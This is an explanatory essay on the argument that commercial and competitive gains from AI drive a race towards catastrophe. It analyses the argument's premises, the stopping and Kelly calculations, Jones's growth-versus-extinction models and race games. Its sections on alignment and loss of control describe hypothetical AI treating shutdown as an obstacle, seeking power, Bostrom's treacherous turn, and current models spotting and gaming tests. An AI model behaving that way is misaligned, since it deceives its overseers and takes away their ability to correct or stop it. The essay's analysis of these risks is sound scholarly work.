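# The argument that the gains from better AI drive a race to catastrophe

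## The argument, premise by premise

According to the ladder argument, developing artificial intelligence (AI) could end in disaster even though nobody wants one. Each new generation of AI, meaning a model or family of models clearly more capable than its developer's previous one, brings gains that people can see and sell. Those gains pay for the next generation and make it attractive to build. Proponents hold that a system will escape human control at some level of capability, which nobody knows in advance, and that developers who keep pursuing the gains will reach that level. They are claiming both that the gains drive a race and that the race ends in catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of civilisation, up to human extinction. The first claim could be true even if the second is false.

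The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Near the end of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in a passage quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*, they picture competing AI companies climbing a ladder in the dark. The first rung pays $10 billion, and each rung after that pays five times as much as the one below it ($50 billion, $250 billion, $1.25 trillion). If anyone reaches the top rung, the ladder explodes and kills everyone, but nobody knows which rung that is. They write that people who cannot stop climbing while that uncertainty remains "predictably die".

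Each rung pays five times as much as the one before. After three rungs a company has collected 310 billion dollars, and the fourth offers 1,250 billion. The next rung always pays more than four times as much as all the earlier rungs combined, so a company never reaches a point where it has most of the money and little left to gain. Whether a sensible company should stop anyway depends on what it stands to lose and on the odds of an explosion, which the passage doesn't give. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured real payoffs that grow this way.

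Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, write as people whose critics accuse them of working towards the world's destruction. They call the book the nearest thing to a canonical case for AI doom, and complain that it offers theory, parables and analogies where a reader would expect evidence. Of the ladder, taken by itself, that is true. An image can show how a set of incentives would lead to disaster. It cannot show that AI companies face those incentives. For that, the passage has to be broken into premises that someone could check:

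1. Each generation brings visible gains. Test results, sales and records of use bear on this directly, which makes it the easiest premise to check.
2. The gains motivate builders to make the next generation. Investment, revenue and the builders' own statements are the relevant evidence, although a flow of money does not by itself reveal the reasons behind it.
3. The threshold is hidden. Nobody can observe it before crossing it, so the evidence has to be indirect: how well developers foresee what a new model can do, and how often their tests miss something.
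4. No builder stops in time, alone or by agreement with others. Decision theory and game theory can show when stopping would be rational. Experiments, the conduct of companies and governments, and the history of other technologies show whether people actually do it.
5. Past the threshold people lose control, and the result is catastrophe. The behaviour of present AI systems offers some evidence, but nobody has yet watched a system cross such a threshold, and much still rests on theory.

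The conclusion depends on all five premises. Someone can accept that developers will build the most capable AI they can and still doubt that it would cause a catastrophe, or fear a catastrophe but expect developers to stop before causing one.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science for governments, describes how developers make one. They first collect and clean a very large body of text, images and other data. They then start pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage of training. The model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units whose connections each have a numerical strength, called a weight. The network predicts the rest of an example from part of it, and an algorithm measures the error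 and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. This goes on for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Pretraining produces a model that has broad knowledge but isn't especially useful, so developers train it further. They give it examples of good answers in a chosen field. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others, based on people's preferences or an automatic check that mathematics or code is correct. Finally, they connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, filters, web access, or tools for carrying out a task over many steps. A model with such tools is called an AI agent.

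More computing power has tended to produce better models because it allows larger networks and more training data. A larger network has more weights in which training can record patterns, and a larger body of data contains more patterns to record. Bengio and colleagues report that larger training runs produced most of the improvement over the past decade. Developers have lately gained more from the later stages of training and from letting a model calculate for longer before it answers, though larger pretraining runs still help. All of this costs money, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that earns more from one generation can therefore buy more computing power for the next. The ladder resembles the real industry most closely in this respect.

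Researchers have observed a relation between computing power and capability, but it does not guarantee further gains in capability. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow because data or energy run short, continue at its present rate, or accelerate sharply because AI systems begin to speed up AI research. The strong form of that last possibility is recursive self-improvement, in which people use AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The gains have also been uneven. By early 2026, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before, and at least 700 million people used leading systems every week. Yet the same systems struggled to count the objects in an image. Tests before release also often overstated how useful a system would be in practice,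 so a higher test score is weaker evidence of a gain than a customer who keeps paying.

### The reward motive and the rivalry motive

In Yudkowsky and Soares's ladder analogy, competing companies receive a payment for each rung they reach, regardless of who else is climbing. A few lines later, they write of fame and riches for whoever reaches a rung first, which is a different incentive. The reward motive is the wish to build the next system for what it will yield, and it would exist without any rival, while the rivalry motive is the wish to build that system because someone else may build it first.

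Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, an analysis written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, lists reasons why a company or government might deploy a powerful and possibly dangerous system. Most of them, such as profit, prestige, cures for diseases and the thrill of discovery, would tempt even a developer with no competitors. The perceived need to keep up and the desire to deploy before someone else does apply only when there are competitors. Power, also on the list, could belong in either group, since people want it for what it lets them do and also want more of it than their opponents have. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, similarly distinguish the pressure of a race, which pushes developers to release systems before adequate testing, from the indifference of companies that accept known risks when profits are at stake.

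A race here means a contest in which each party moves faster, or accepts more risk, than it would if the others held back. By this definition, ten companies that each build at full speed purely for the money are not racing. The claim that the gains drive a race therefore depends on the rivalry motive. A monopolist improving its AI for the reward alone could also reach the threshold, perhaps more slowly, so the claim that somebody eventually reaches it doesn't depend on rivalry.

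The best remedy depends on whether developers are racing mainly out of fear of their rivals or for the prize. If all the leading developers agree to halt, and inspectors can verify the halt, each developer loses its fear that another will pull ahead. The agreement may then hold if fear was the main motive, but if the prize was, every party still has a reason to cheat or leave. Taxes on profit and strict liability for damage make the prize smaller. They might restrain a company with no rivals, but they would do little to restrain a government that believes an adversary is about to gain a military advantage.

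In practice the motives reinforce each other, because a larger prize makes it worse to lose to a rival. Carlsmith describes how this can spiral. Safety work takes time away from capability work, so a developer that would have been careful on its own cuts corners to keep its place, which gives its competitors a reason to cut more. He does not treat the spiral as inevitable. He notes that drug companies also profit from being first, yet the pharmaceutical industry has not raced to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, liability and market forces prevent it.

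The reward motive has its own defect, an externality, which is economists' term for a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. A company that deploys a risky system keeps the profit, but everyone shares the danger. Carlsmith compares this with carbon emissions but notes that a polluter suffers little from its own share of the warming, whereas the head of an AI company would die in an AI catastrophe like everyone else. That ought to make builders more careful than polluters, but he thinks it may not make them careful enough, because any single deployment may add only a little to the danger and because people have often knowingly risked their lives for power, glory or a cause.

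### Alignment and loss of control

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers intend. Developers can train for it only indirectly, by rewarding the outputs they can observe, and a system may produce the right outputs in training for reasons that will not hold in other situations. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 summary of the institute's case, describes modern AI systems as grown rather than designed, because engineers choose the training method and the data but cannot explain why the finished network produces a particular output.

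On this account, developers can fail in two ways. They may choose a target that leaves out something they care about, or they may fail to instil the target they chose. MIRI considers the second failure more basic and illustrates it with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it produced people with a taste for sugar and fat, which served reproduction well until junk food was invented. The analogy is suggestive, though developers can inspect and retrain a model, and natural selection has no equivalent process.

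Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system that acts against their interests. Misalignment alone does not amount to this, since developers routinely retrain faulty models. MIRI argues that misalignment can lead to loss of control because of what makes AI systems useful. Customers want systems that can complete long and difficult tasks, which requires working around obstacles. If such a system's goal differs from the one its developers intended, a person who tries to change that goal or switch the system off becomes an obstacle too. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, so the system would also have reason to seek them. The argument does not assume that the system hates people or has a survival instinct. A weak system that behaves this way is a nuisance, but MIRI argues that if a system is more capable than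 the people around it, they may have only one attempt to get its goal right.

People dispute how far actual systems behave like this, and whether one particular step would be the fatal one. The reviewer at Transformer agrees that developers must at some point stop building more capable systems, but finds a gap near the end of the argument. In the reviewer's view, the book asserts that AI would have alien goals without explaining why those goals would necessarily lead to extermination. Carlsmith is more careful here, because he splits the final step into three claims, and a reader might well accept the first and reject the others. The first is that deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage. The second is that the problem grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. The third is that this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe,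 meaning it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

### Earlier forms of the argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom told a version of the story in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage also published separately as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. In his story, AI systems drive cars and steer military robots, and they occasionally have fatal accidents. After each accident, engineers build a smarter system, which has fewer accidents. People naturally conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers later test a much more general system in a sealed environment. It behaves better as they make it more intelligent, so they let it out.

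The next step is what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. An AI system with the wrong goal does best by cooperating while it is weak, but no longer needs to once it is strong. This can happen without deliberate concealment. A system meant to make its sponsor happy might please him with good work for years, until it becomes capable enough to discover that electrodes in his brain would make him happy more reliably. The climbers on the ladder merely have no information about the top, whereas the people in Bostrom's story have a long and accurate record that misleads them, because increased safety was itself one of the gains from better AI.

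Some evidence from 2025 modestly supports the premise of a hidden threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and more often exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. This does not amount to a treacherous turn, but it does make a threshold harder to locate by testing.

Carlsmith, writing seven years after Bostrom, addresses the decision to deploy. Badly misaligned products mostly fail in the market, because nobody will buy a house-cleaning robot that kills the cat. Unsafe products are also expensive for their makers, and he cites the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which had direct costs of about 20 billion dollars. He worries about a system that does excellent work during testing but would seek power in circumstances the tests did not cover. He imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees cleverer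 than people. The chimpanzees are at first confined to a laboratory, where they do low-stakes intellectual tasks for food and entertainment, but they could clearly design vaccines and devise effective political strategies. Then a pandemic breaks out. Some people would use the chimpanzees whatever the risk, and those who refused would lose elections and fall behind their competitors. Carlsmith's premise is that misaligned systems of this kind will be much easier to build than aligned ones, and that their usefulness will still make them look attractive enough to deploy.

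Before the ladder, Yudkowsky had used the image of a bomb, in a 2023 interview with the podcast Bankless published as *Full Transcript*. He recalled that physicists in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but correctly calculated that it almost certainly would not. AI, he said, is like a bomb that anyone can make out of laundry detergent. Such bombs "spit out gold" as they get larger, until one is large enough to ignite the atmosphere, and nobody can calculate how large that is. When the host suggested that the danger lay in everybody using ChatGPT to produce gold, Yudkowsky replied that people could run an existing model any number of times without harm, and that the danger lay in building bigger ones. If one system turned out not to be lethal, he expected its builders to make another that yielded more.

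The gold is attractive even without a rival, so this image isolates the reward motive better than the ladder does. It also offers the best available contrast with the premise of a hidden threshold, because the physicists could settle the matter by calculation before the test. Yudkowsky doubted that he could persuade politicians to act on a threshold that scientists could not compute, and he expected no useful warning from smaller disasters. He predicted that superintelligence, AI that surpasses all of humanity at every mental task, would kill everyone before weaker systems had killed a million people.

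### The weaker conclusion

MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Many people who take the danger seriously give much lower estimates. Carlsmith estimated a roughly 5 percent chance of an existential catastrophe of the kind he describes by 2070, and raised the figure to more than 10 percent in 2022. Grey and Segerie say that more capable systems create risks on a larger scale, but that good futures remain possible, though not by default. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, as saying at one point that 10 percent within twenty years is a reasonable figure for governments, and at another that he actually thinks the risk is above 50 percent.

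Part of this spread arises because the argument needs all five premises to hold. If someone finds each premise 80 percent likely, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. At 90 percent each, it is 59 percent. To get above 90 percent overall, a person has to be about 98 percent sure of every premise. A reader can therefore find every step persuasive and still doubt the conclusion. This calculation covers only one route to disaster, and other routes would add to the total probability.

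The weaker conclusion is that the gains raise the risk of catastrophe without making it certain. It does not need every premise that the strong version needs. It is enough that greater capability makes severe harm more likely or more extensive, and that the gains lead builders to accept more of that risk than they otherwise would. The conclusion can hold even if the danger rises gradually over many generations of AI, with no single fatal step, and even if some builders stop while others go on.

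The weaker conclusion does not automatically support the same policy. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international authority to monitor every cluster of more than eight of the best chips of 2024, and they want to outlaw the publication of research into more powerful AI techniques. If the alternative is near-certain death, almost any sacrifice is justified. If the risk is 10 percent, the case for drastic measures may still be strong because the stakes are so high, but anyone making it has to weigh the danger against the medicines and other benefits that a halt would delay, and ask how much of the danger the halt would remove.

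## When one builder should stop

In this example, a single builder is on the ladder, with no competitors. Each rung multiplies the builder's wealth by five and carries a probability p of death. Before each rung, the builder can climb or stop and keep what they have. The numbers here are illustrative, because nobody knows the payoffs or risks of real AI systems well enough to use real values.

### The stopping calculation

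A builder who cares only about average money compares present wealth with five times that amount, multiplied by 1 − p, the chance of surviving to spend it. Climbing is better when 5 × (1 − p) is greater than 1, which holds for any p below 80%. Present wealth cancels out of the comparison, so the answer is the same on every rung and this builder never stops. If each rung carries a 5% risk, climbing ten rungs multiplies expected money about 5.8 million times and gives the builder a 40% chance of dying. After fifty rungs the chance of survival is about 8%, but the average keeps rising because each climb multiplies a survivor's wealth by five while reducing the chance of survival by only 5%.

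Hardly anyone values money in this way. Economists use the word utility for how much an outcome is worth to a person, and a common assumption is that utility grows with the logarithm of wealth. Going from 1 million dollars to 5 million is then worth as much as going from 5 million to 25 million. Each rung adds ln 5, or about 1.6 units of utility. If death costs V units, the builder should climb when

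(1 − p) × ln 5 > p × V, that is, when p < ln 5 / (ln 5 + V).

For V = 10 the limit is about 14%, and for V = 100 it is 1.6%. A builder with V = 10 regards death as no worse than losing all but one dollar in every 22,000, which is fairly reckless. V rises with each rung, because a richer builder loses more by dying, so the limit falls. Someone who starts at V = 10 and faces a 10% risk of death on each rung should climb three rungs and then stop. By then they will have run a 27% risk of death and, if still alive, will be 125 times richer.

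The ladder has one fatal rung in an unknown place, so a constant risk doesn't quite describe it. Suppose the fatal rung is equally likely to be any of twenty. The first step has a 1 in 20 chance of being fatal. Each safe step rules out one rung, so the risk of the next step rises to 1 in 19, then 1 in 18. The builder with V = 10 stops after seven rungs, which carry a 35% chance of death in total. The builder with V = 100 never starts. The builder who maximises expected money is willing to climb nineteen rungs, with a 95% chance of death.

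A sensible builder can therefore stop even when the threshold is hidden. In this example, though, the builder knows that the ladder has twenty rungs and that one is fatal. A builder who isn't sure that any rung is fatal may take each safe step as evidence that the ladder is harmless, as the engineers do in Bostrom's story, and keep climbing while the danger grows.

### The Kelly criterion

The Kelly criterion is a rule for repeated bets. It gives the share of their money that gamblers should stake each time to make it grow as fast as possible in the long run. The blogger Scott Alexander applied it to AI in 2023 on Astral Codex Ten. In his example, a gambler starts with 1,000 dollars and guesses coin flips correctly 75% of the time, doubling the stake with each correct guess and losing it with each wrong one. Staking everything on five flips in a row gives the highest average, about 7,600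 dollars, but leaves the gambler with nothing 76% of the time. For an even-money bet, the Kelly stake is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which here is 75% minus 25%, or half the gambler's money.

The rule maximises the average logarithm of wealth. If the gambler stakes a share f, that average changes by 0.75 × ln(1 + f) + 0.25 × ln(1 − f) on each flip. The second term falls towards minus infinity as f approaches 1, so a gambler following the rule never stakes everything while there is any chance of losing, however good the odds.

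Alexander considers science and technology very good bets overall. Some, such as leaded petrol and thalidomide, went badly, but society mostly recovered. A technology that could destroy the world is different, he argues, because pursuing it stakes everything. Ten technologies like nuclear power, each with even odds of going well, would probably leave a rich world that had suffered some accidents. Ten like AI with the same odds would leave a 1 in 1,024 chance that anyone was alive. He makes an exception for minute risks, since the first vaccination might conceivably have produced a deadly germ. The strict rule doesn't allow that exception, because any chance of an infinite loss outweighs every finite gain. Treating death as a large but finite loss V, as in the stopping calculation, allows it, but also makes some risk of death acceptable.

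Commenters on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the Kelly criterion maximises expected utility only when utility is logarithmic. Another commenter drew the opposite lesson from Kelly, arguing that because AI research consists of many projects, people can make small bets, watch the results, and bet more if things go well. This is good advice for a technology whose dangers show up first in small accidents. It helps much less if the threshold is hidden, since taking smaller steps reduces the total risk only if the builder learns something between them.

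Refusing a technology has downsides too. Alexander quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argues that activists who held back nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s increased reliance on fossil fuels and so helped cause climate change. A reader adds that a one-in-a-million risk from AI should hardly matter to anyone who expects a 10% chance of civilisation-ending nuclear war within a century. The stopping calculation can include these other dangers. Suppose a builder with V = 100 has a 10% chance of dying from something else if they stay put, and one more rung would remove that danger. The highest acceptable risk from climbing then rises from 1.6% to about 11%. If the rung would not change that danger, the limit stays at 1.6%. This objection to stopping is therefore strong only if AI would reduce the other dangers, and it is weaker against a delay than against a permanent refusal.

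### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, studied the same trade-off for a whole society. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines that people can run an advanced AI for T years. Consumption per person grows at a rate g in that time, from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), but each year carries a risk δ of extinction, so humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). It is worth continuing as long as

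δ × v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

Here u(c) is the utility of a year lived at consumption c, and u′(c) is the extra utility from consuming slightly more. The ratio v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values the remaining life of a 40-year-old American at about 10 million dollars. Over 40 years, that is 250,000 dollars a year, or roughly six times average consumption. At present incomes, starting the AI therefore makes sense only if it delivers more than six percentage points of growth for every point of annual extinction risk.

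How long people should run the AI depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Jones measures this with γ. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic and has no upper limit. When γ is above 1, utility is ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), which stays below ū however much people consume. Jones sets the growth rate g at 10%, five times the long-run American rate, and the annual extinction risk δ at 1%, a value he calls "completely made up". With γ = 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a 1-in-3 chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% risk. If δ is 2%, they should not start at all, whatever the value of γ.

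If every rung of the ladder permanently multiplies everyone's consumption by five, Jones's utility functions give the largest risk of extinction worth accepting on each rung. In the column for money alone, utility is proportional to consumption.

| Rung | Consumption afterwards | Money alone | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 times today's | 80% | 21% | 12% | 7% |
| Second | 25 times | 80% | 17% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
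| Third | 125 times | 80% | 15% | 0.5% | 0.01% |

The third rung is far more attractive than the first when measured in dollars. But with γ = 2, it is not worth even a 1% risk, because people who already consume 25 times as much as today would gain little from consuming more.

Jones's second model replaces the annual risk with a single one, which people run at the moment they deploy the AI. They should deploy it if δ is below

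δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI),

where U is the total utility of everyone alive over time, with later years counting for less. If AI raises growth from 2% to 10% for good, the cutoff δ* is about 35% when utility is almost logarithmic, 4.9% when γ = 2 and 1.9% when γ = 3. Even an AI that made consumption infinite overnight would raise the last two cutoffs only to 7.1% and 2.6%. The arithmetic for γ = 2 is simple. People today are one seventh short of the ceiling on utility, and on Jones's assumptions ordinary growth would make up half of that shortfall anyway, so infinite consumption is worth a risk of one in fourteen. With logarithmic utility there is no ceiling, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that result unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature uses values of γ above 1.

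### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones then lets AI also reduce ordinary mortality. If it halves the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years, and the cutoff rises from 4.9% to 29% for γ = 2 and from 1.9% to 26.5% for γ = 3. The ceiling on utility limits the gain from more consumption but not the gain from a longer life, which adds years in which people enjoy whatever they have. A lower risk of dying from cancer can therefore offset a higher risk of dying in a catastrophe.

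Giving more weight to the future makes this effect stronger. If AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, a lower discount rate reduces the cutoff for γ = 2 from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more of the future is at stake. If the AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the cutoff from about 30% to 91%. Jones checks this with a simpler case. If the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, the population doubles, and someone who adds up everybody's utility would accept a 50% risk of extinction to achieve this.

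Jones admits that his models treat a 10% chance of human extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people think extinction is worse. Counting it as worse would lower the cutoffs. Halved mortality is also an assumption, since a system could speed up software and office work enormously without curing heart disease.

It matters as much that Jones's model offers only two options, deploying now or never deploying. Houlden's extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds the option of a pause. After a correction to the code in August 2025, the best policy under some of its assumptions was to pause for a while. Even in Jones's own equations, a pause can be worthwhile if it reduces the risk slightly. With γ = 2, halved mortality and a present risk of 20%, comfortably below the 29% cutoff, waiting a year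 is still better than deploying at once if safety work in that year brings the risk below about 19.7%. The prospect of longer lives may justify accepting a large risk if nobody can reduce it, but it is no reason to skip safety work that would make the risk smaller.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones has since given reasons to doubt the 10% growth rate, at least for the near future. A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. Tasks that machines cannot yet do, which Jones calls weak links, limit the gains from the tasks they can do. Weak links delay the gains from AI but may bring the dangers forward, since a criminal needs only one weak point in a bank or a virology laboratory. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) takes Jones's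 argument to mean that AI will have a modest effect on growth for at least the next decade or two. In Jones's first model, an annual extinction risk of 1% is worth running only if growth exceeds 6%.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In later work Jones assumes that people will develop AI and asks what they should pay to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's economic output to avoid a disease that killed about 0.3% of people. He then derives a formula for the share of income, s, that a purely selfish person would want to spend:

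s / (1 − s) = η × δ × Ṽ.

Here η is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and Ṽ is the value of a person's remaining life, about 180 times annual consumption. With the cautious values η = 0.01, δ = 1% and Ṽ = 180, the answer is 1.8%.

In the fuller version, society faces a 1% risk over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year, which lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best share averaged 8.1% and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In a third of them the best share was zero, typically because the risk was tiny or the spending achieved little. The case for spending therefore depends heavily on how effective safety work is, which Jones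 assumes rather than measures.

These figures give no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis implies governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even without special concern for the distant future.

### The externality and the problem of consent

Jones's calculations are for a society deciding on behalf of all its members. An AI company decides for itself, and because of the externality it may accept far more risk than everyone else would. Suppose a rung multiplies the builder's wealth by five and raises everyone else's by 10%, and that death would lower each person's logarithmic utility by 10 units. The builder should accept a risk of up to 14%, but everyone else less than 1%. For any risk in between, a builder who takes full account of their own death will still climb, against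 the interests of almost everybody.

If a life is valued at 10 million dollars, compensating one American for a 1% risk of death costs 100,000 dollars. Compensating about 340 million Americans costs 34 trillion dollars, which is more than the sixth rung of the ladder pays. In a set of slides, Jones writes that AI laboratories "do not internalize the risks to all of us", and he asks whether governments should tax the specialised chips that AI needs and spend the revenue on safety. Such a charge has to be collected in advance, because nobody can sue for damages after extinction.

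Compensating people for a risk doesn't mean they agreed to it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, describes a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Almost any passenger would refuse. Häggström compares this with the decision by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to release GPT-5, although Altman did not ask the people he might put at risk. Häggström grants that GPT-5 could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it could also put far more lives at risk, and nobody could reliably estimate the probability.

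Häggström takes up an objection to asking everyone, raised by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If every affected person has a veto, almost no large engineering project can go ahead, but without vetoes some people bear risks they haven't agreed to. Häggström concludes that the medical idea of informed consent does not carry over to such projects. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and he says that nothing like this has happened. Democratic consent demands less than individual consent, since a majority could still expose a minority to a danger the minority rejects. But it would take the decision away from the people who collect most of the reward and give it to voters, including those who bear most of the risk.

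A risk limit that seems acceptable for one release can also become unacceptable over many. Aaronson has said he would tolerate a 2% chance of extinction to develop AI, partly because AI might prevent other disasters. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model. At 2% per release, the chance of survival falls below one half after 35 releases, and several companies are releasing models.

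### The inputs nobody can measure

The reward motive alone can lead a careful builder who makes no mistakes to take a serious risk of catastrophe, but only if the builder has certain preferences. A builder with logarithmic utility may knowingly accept a one-in-three chance of death. If extra wealth soon loses its value, however, a sole builder stops after a rung or two unless the next system promises something other than wealth, such as a longer life. The externality is a more dependable problem, because wherever the builder would stop, people who share the danger but receive less of the gain would usually want to stop sooner.

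The most important input is the probability of disaster, and nobody can observe it. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Häggström reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the risk at 10 to 25%. These are opinions, and there is no record of past catastrophes to check them against. If Amodei's range is right and γ = 2, the risk is above Jones's 4.9% cutoff for faster growth alone but below his 29% cutoff for faster growth with halved mortality. Whether the gamble is worth taking then depends on a medical breakthrough that may not happen.

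Curvature is hardly easier to estimate. Economists can study how people trade money against small risks at today's incomes, but nobody has observed those choices at 25 times today's consumption, where γ = 1 and γ = 2 give such different answers. The effect of safety spending is unknown for the same reason as the risk itself. People can therefore find defensible values to support whichever choice they already prefer, building or stopping. Once there are rivals, a builder also has to guess whether stopping would remove the danger or just let someone else take the next step.

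## What changes when there are rivals

If a builder stops while a rival carries on, the rival is more likely to win the prize. Each builder therefore has to consider what the other will do, and game theory is the mathematical study of such decisions. A central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone, as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race, though both would prefer that neither did. In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if and only if it expects restraint from the other, so mutual restraint and a race are both equilibria.

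### A race for a single prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a model that many later ones build on. In it, n teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level, so the losing teams' precautions don't affect this risk.

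A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, its payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, the teams are close in skill, and one of them can win by dropping its precautions.

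Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e / μ. It also runs an extra risk ε in the cases it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The two balance when

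s = μ / (e × n),

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is one half.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x / (en − e + 1), again up to 1. Strong teams can afford precautions and weak ones gamble. If everybody knows everybody's capability, the leading team looks only at its lead over the runner-up, Δ, and chooses s = Δ / e. At that level the runner-up has nothing to gain by cutting its own precautions, so a leader with a narrow lead takes few of them. For μ = 2, these rules give the following chances of disaster:

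| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does too, and so, more surprisingly, does knowing more about capabilities. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams reduce the danger, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to take risks. At e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. When μ and e are both low, it can be safer for teams to know all the capabilities than only their own. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if teams know all the capabilities and 78% if they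 know only their own.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Some team always builds the AI, so nobody can halt the race. The teams choose once and cannot respond to each other's choices. They gain nothing short of the final prize. The treatment of disaster matters most. Enmity, e, is the gap between winning and losing divided by the gap between winning and disaster, so it falls if disaster gets worse and the other outcomes stay the same. If the gap between winning and disaster is a hundred times the gap between winning and losing, e is 0.01. If μ = 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, up to a hundred teams with that e would all choose total safety. Armstrong and colleagues found a race to the bottom among teams that fear losing nearly as much as disaster, or that can win mainly by taking risks.

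### One payoff table, four games

A smaller example adds the option of not building. Its numbers are only illustrative. Two sides each choose whether to build or wait. If both wait, each gets 40. If at least one builds and there is no disaster, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 20. If both build, they are equally likely to win. In a disaster, each side loses D. The probability of disaster is 10% if one side builds and 40% if both do.

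A side that races alone gets 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × D, and the side that waits gets 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × D. If both race, each gets 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × D, where 60 is the average of 100 for winning and 20 for losing. In the last row of the table, a rival's safe victory is worth −200 instead of 20, as it might be if the loser expected subjugation, and the risk when both race is 20% instead of 40%.

| Case | If the other side waits: race / wait | If the other side races: race / wait | Game |
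|---|---|---|---|
| D = 0 | 90 / 40 | 36 / 18 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| D = 100 | 80 / 40 | −4 / 8 | One side should yield |
| D = 600 | 30 / 40 | −204 / −42 | Neither races |
| D = 600, rival's victory −200, joint risk 20% | 30 / 40 | −160 / −240 | Trust dilemma |

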